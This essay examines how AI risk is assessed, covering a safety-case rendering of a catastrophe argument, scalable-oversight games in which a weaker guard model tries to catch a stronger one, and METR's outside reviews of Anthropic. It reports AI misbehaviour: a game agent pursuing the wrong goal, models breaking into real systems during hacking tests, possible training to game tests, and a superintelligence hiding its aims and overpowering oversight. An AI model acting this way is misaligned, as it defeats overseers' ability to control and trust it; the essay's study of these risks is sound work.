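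The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* says that, days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic cited its own report to argue that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Anthropic was therefore already using an argument that METR considered far from adequate to support a decision about whether to continue. By late September, Anthropic had reported slowing some of its training to improve safety.

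### The case for catastrophe, written as a safety case

Arguments that AI will be disastrous can be unsound too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a way to check whether the person making a decision understands the case for it. To give the method a hard test, the paper sets out the central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the form that engineers use for safety cases.

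In their version, the top claim is that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence using current techniques, it will cause a civilizational catastrophe. Four supporting claims must all hold for the top claim to hold.

| Claim | What it means | Where the support is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Current techniques can produce superintelligence | Past growth in ability may not continue that far |
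| Unaligned | Such a system would not share the goal of human survival | Some key experiments used narrow systems |
| Overpowers | It could defeat human oversight | Analyses of how it would gain power have had little formal review |
| Irreversible | The first lethal failure would be final, with no usable warning | The claim that it would hide its aims rests partly on theory |

In one of the narrow experiments, researchers trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always sat at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ran past it to the end. It had learned a different goal from the one they intended. Whether this result carries over to large language models is disputed.

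Unlike the others, the first claim is not needed to support the top claim, which begins with "if anyone builds" and so could be true even if superintelligence were out of reach. But whether superintelligence is reachable matters to a government deciding what to do.

If someone gave each of the argument's four claims a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To be 99% sure of all four, they would need to be about 99.75% sure of each. The total risk could be higher than the chance that all four hold, because AI could also cause a catastrophe in other ways. Barrett and colleagues note that the book's framing leaves out disasters caused by weaker systems, for example if malicious people misused them.

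They suspected that nobody could fully answer all the serious objections to the argument. They also pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares's call for an international treaty to stop development depends on the further claims that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that countries need it now. They thought the book argued for these claims far less fully.

The formula applies to this case just as it does to a company's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone claims a 99% chance of doom. A reader gives the argument a 20% chance of being unsound, and thinks the risk would be 10% if it is. The total is

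0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.10 ≈ 81%

Here the correction lowers the risk, but not enough to change what a sensible person would do. Even a reader who gave the argument only a 1% chance of being sound would estimate the risk to be at least about 1%.

The 0.5% and the 81% need not conflict, because Anthropic's report is about models that existed in July 2026 and the book is about a superintelligence that nobody has built. If both were about the same system, nobody could consistently be 90% sure that the report's argument is sound and 80% sure that the book's is.

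Barrett and colleagues explain why superintelligence is much harder to assess than most engineering projects. Regulators often approve machines that don't exist yet, such as a new reactor, by relying on earlier machines and mature theory. Colliders seem to fit this pattern fairly well. Superintelligence has no close predecessor or mature theory, so reviewers can judge only the quality of the reasoning. They recommend designing decisions so that people learn as they go, for example through gradual deployment. This helps only while people can still reverse a step that goes wrong.

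### Whether anyone can calculate a Compton constant

Tegmark wants companies to replace words like "low" with a number. In May 2025 he told the *Guardian* that it was not enough for a company building superintelligence to feel good about its plans, and that it should calculate the Compton constant, the probability that people will lose control of the system. His own figure was 90%. He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for common safety rules.

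Tegmark had just published *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) with Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni. They studied whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one, treating this as a contest between a guard and a system trying to get past it. They had models play four games, including a debate and a search for backdoors in computer code, and measured how the results changed with the models' general ability. They then calculated how well supervision would work in a chain, where each trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one that becomes the next guard.

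The gap in ability was measured on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games out of eleven. When the final system was 400 points above the first guard, the chain succeeded about 52% of the time in the debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

Tegmark's figure is understandable given failure rates of around 90% in most of the games, but those rates are not the probability of losing control of the world. To infer that probability from them, a person has to assume that companies build a system far more capable than its supervisors, that it tries to escape, that this kind of supervision is the main protection, and that the games resemble the real contest. Tegmark finds these assumptions plausible. Someone who expects developers to align the system, or to stop before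 it becomes so much more capable than its supervisors, would estimate a much lower probability from the same results.

A company could calculate parts of the answer, such as how often its monitors catch a model that researchers have told to misbehave. These calculations give P(X|A), the risk if their assumptions are right. The company would have to use judgement for the rest, as Compton did.

Publishing a risk estimate would still be useful if the company also published its assumptions. Critics could see which assumptions they disagreed with, and anyone could compare the estimate with a limit on acceptable risk. But several companies might arrive at the same figure because they shared the same mistake, and people might take their agreement as evidence that the figure was right.

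### Who checks the companies

CERN and Brookhaven chose their own reviewers, some of whom had a stake in the result. AI companies write their own reviews. Anthropic's includes an assessment of its argument by the company's model Claude, which is an odd choice of reviewer because the question is whether such models can be trusted. Claude did raise at least one real concern, about whether Anthropic's training might have taught models to do well on its tests.

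Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report. Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so and thinks it should next time.

METR is the closest thing to an independent check. Early in 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic has since given METR more access. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the company announced in October that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over what they published about risk.

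Outside scrutiny has already helped Anthropic find one of its own mistakes. In July, it disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's search of about 141,000 test records had missed some records. Anthropic found the missing records, and a fourth incident, while gathering records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

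Giving reviewers more access does not mean that the public can check the evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's October review and did neither. A few weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

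That is a reasonable motive, and helping rivals speed up could itself be dangerous. But Kent could check the RHIC committee's calculations himself, while someone in his position today would have to trust METR.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that nobody should treat METR as one. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it has given METR.

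METR's reviews of Anthropic are harsher than anything the official collider reviewers wrote about the LHC, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of bias. The complaint about authority is stronger, because METR can call a safety case inadequate but cannot stop a company from training the next model.

American states have begun to require some outside review. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027. OpenAI (2026) explains in a published framework how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice. Outsiders can use such documents to see what a company has promised, but not to check whether it keeps its promises.

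Illinois goes further, with a law signed in July 2026 that will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). CERN's last review would not count as an independent audit, because most of the panel worked for CERN. Personal ties like those at METR are harder to judge, because a rule as strict as the one for accountants might exclude many of the people who understand the systems best, as it would have in particle physics.

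Auditors will also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are talking about audits before the science can support them. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to take control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an outsider to verify. It is far easier for an auditor to establish whether a company ran the tests it promised than whether those tests would catch a dangerous model.

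Another limitation is that a yearly audit may come after a company has trained and deployed several new models, whereas the collider reviewers reported before the machines started.
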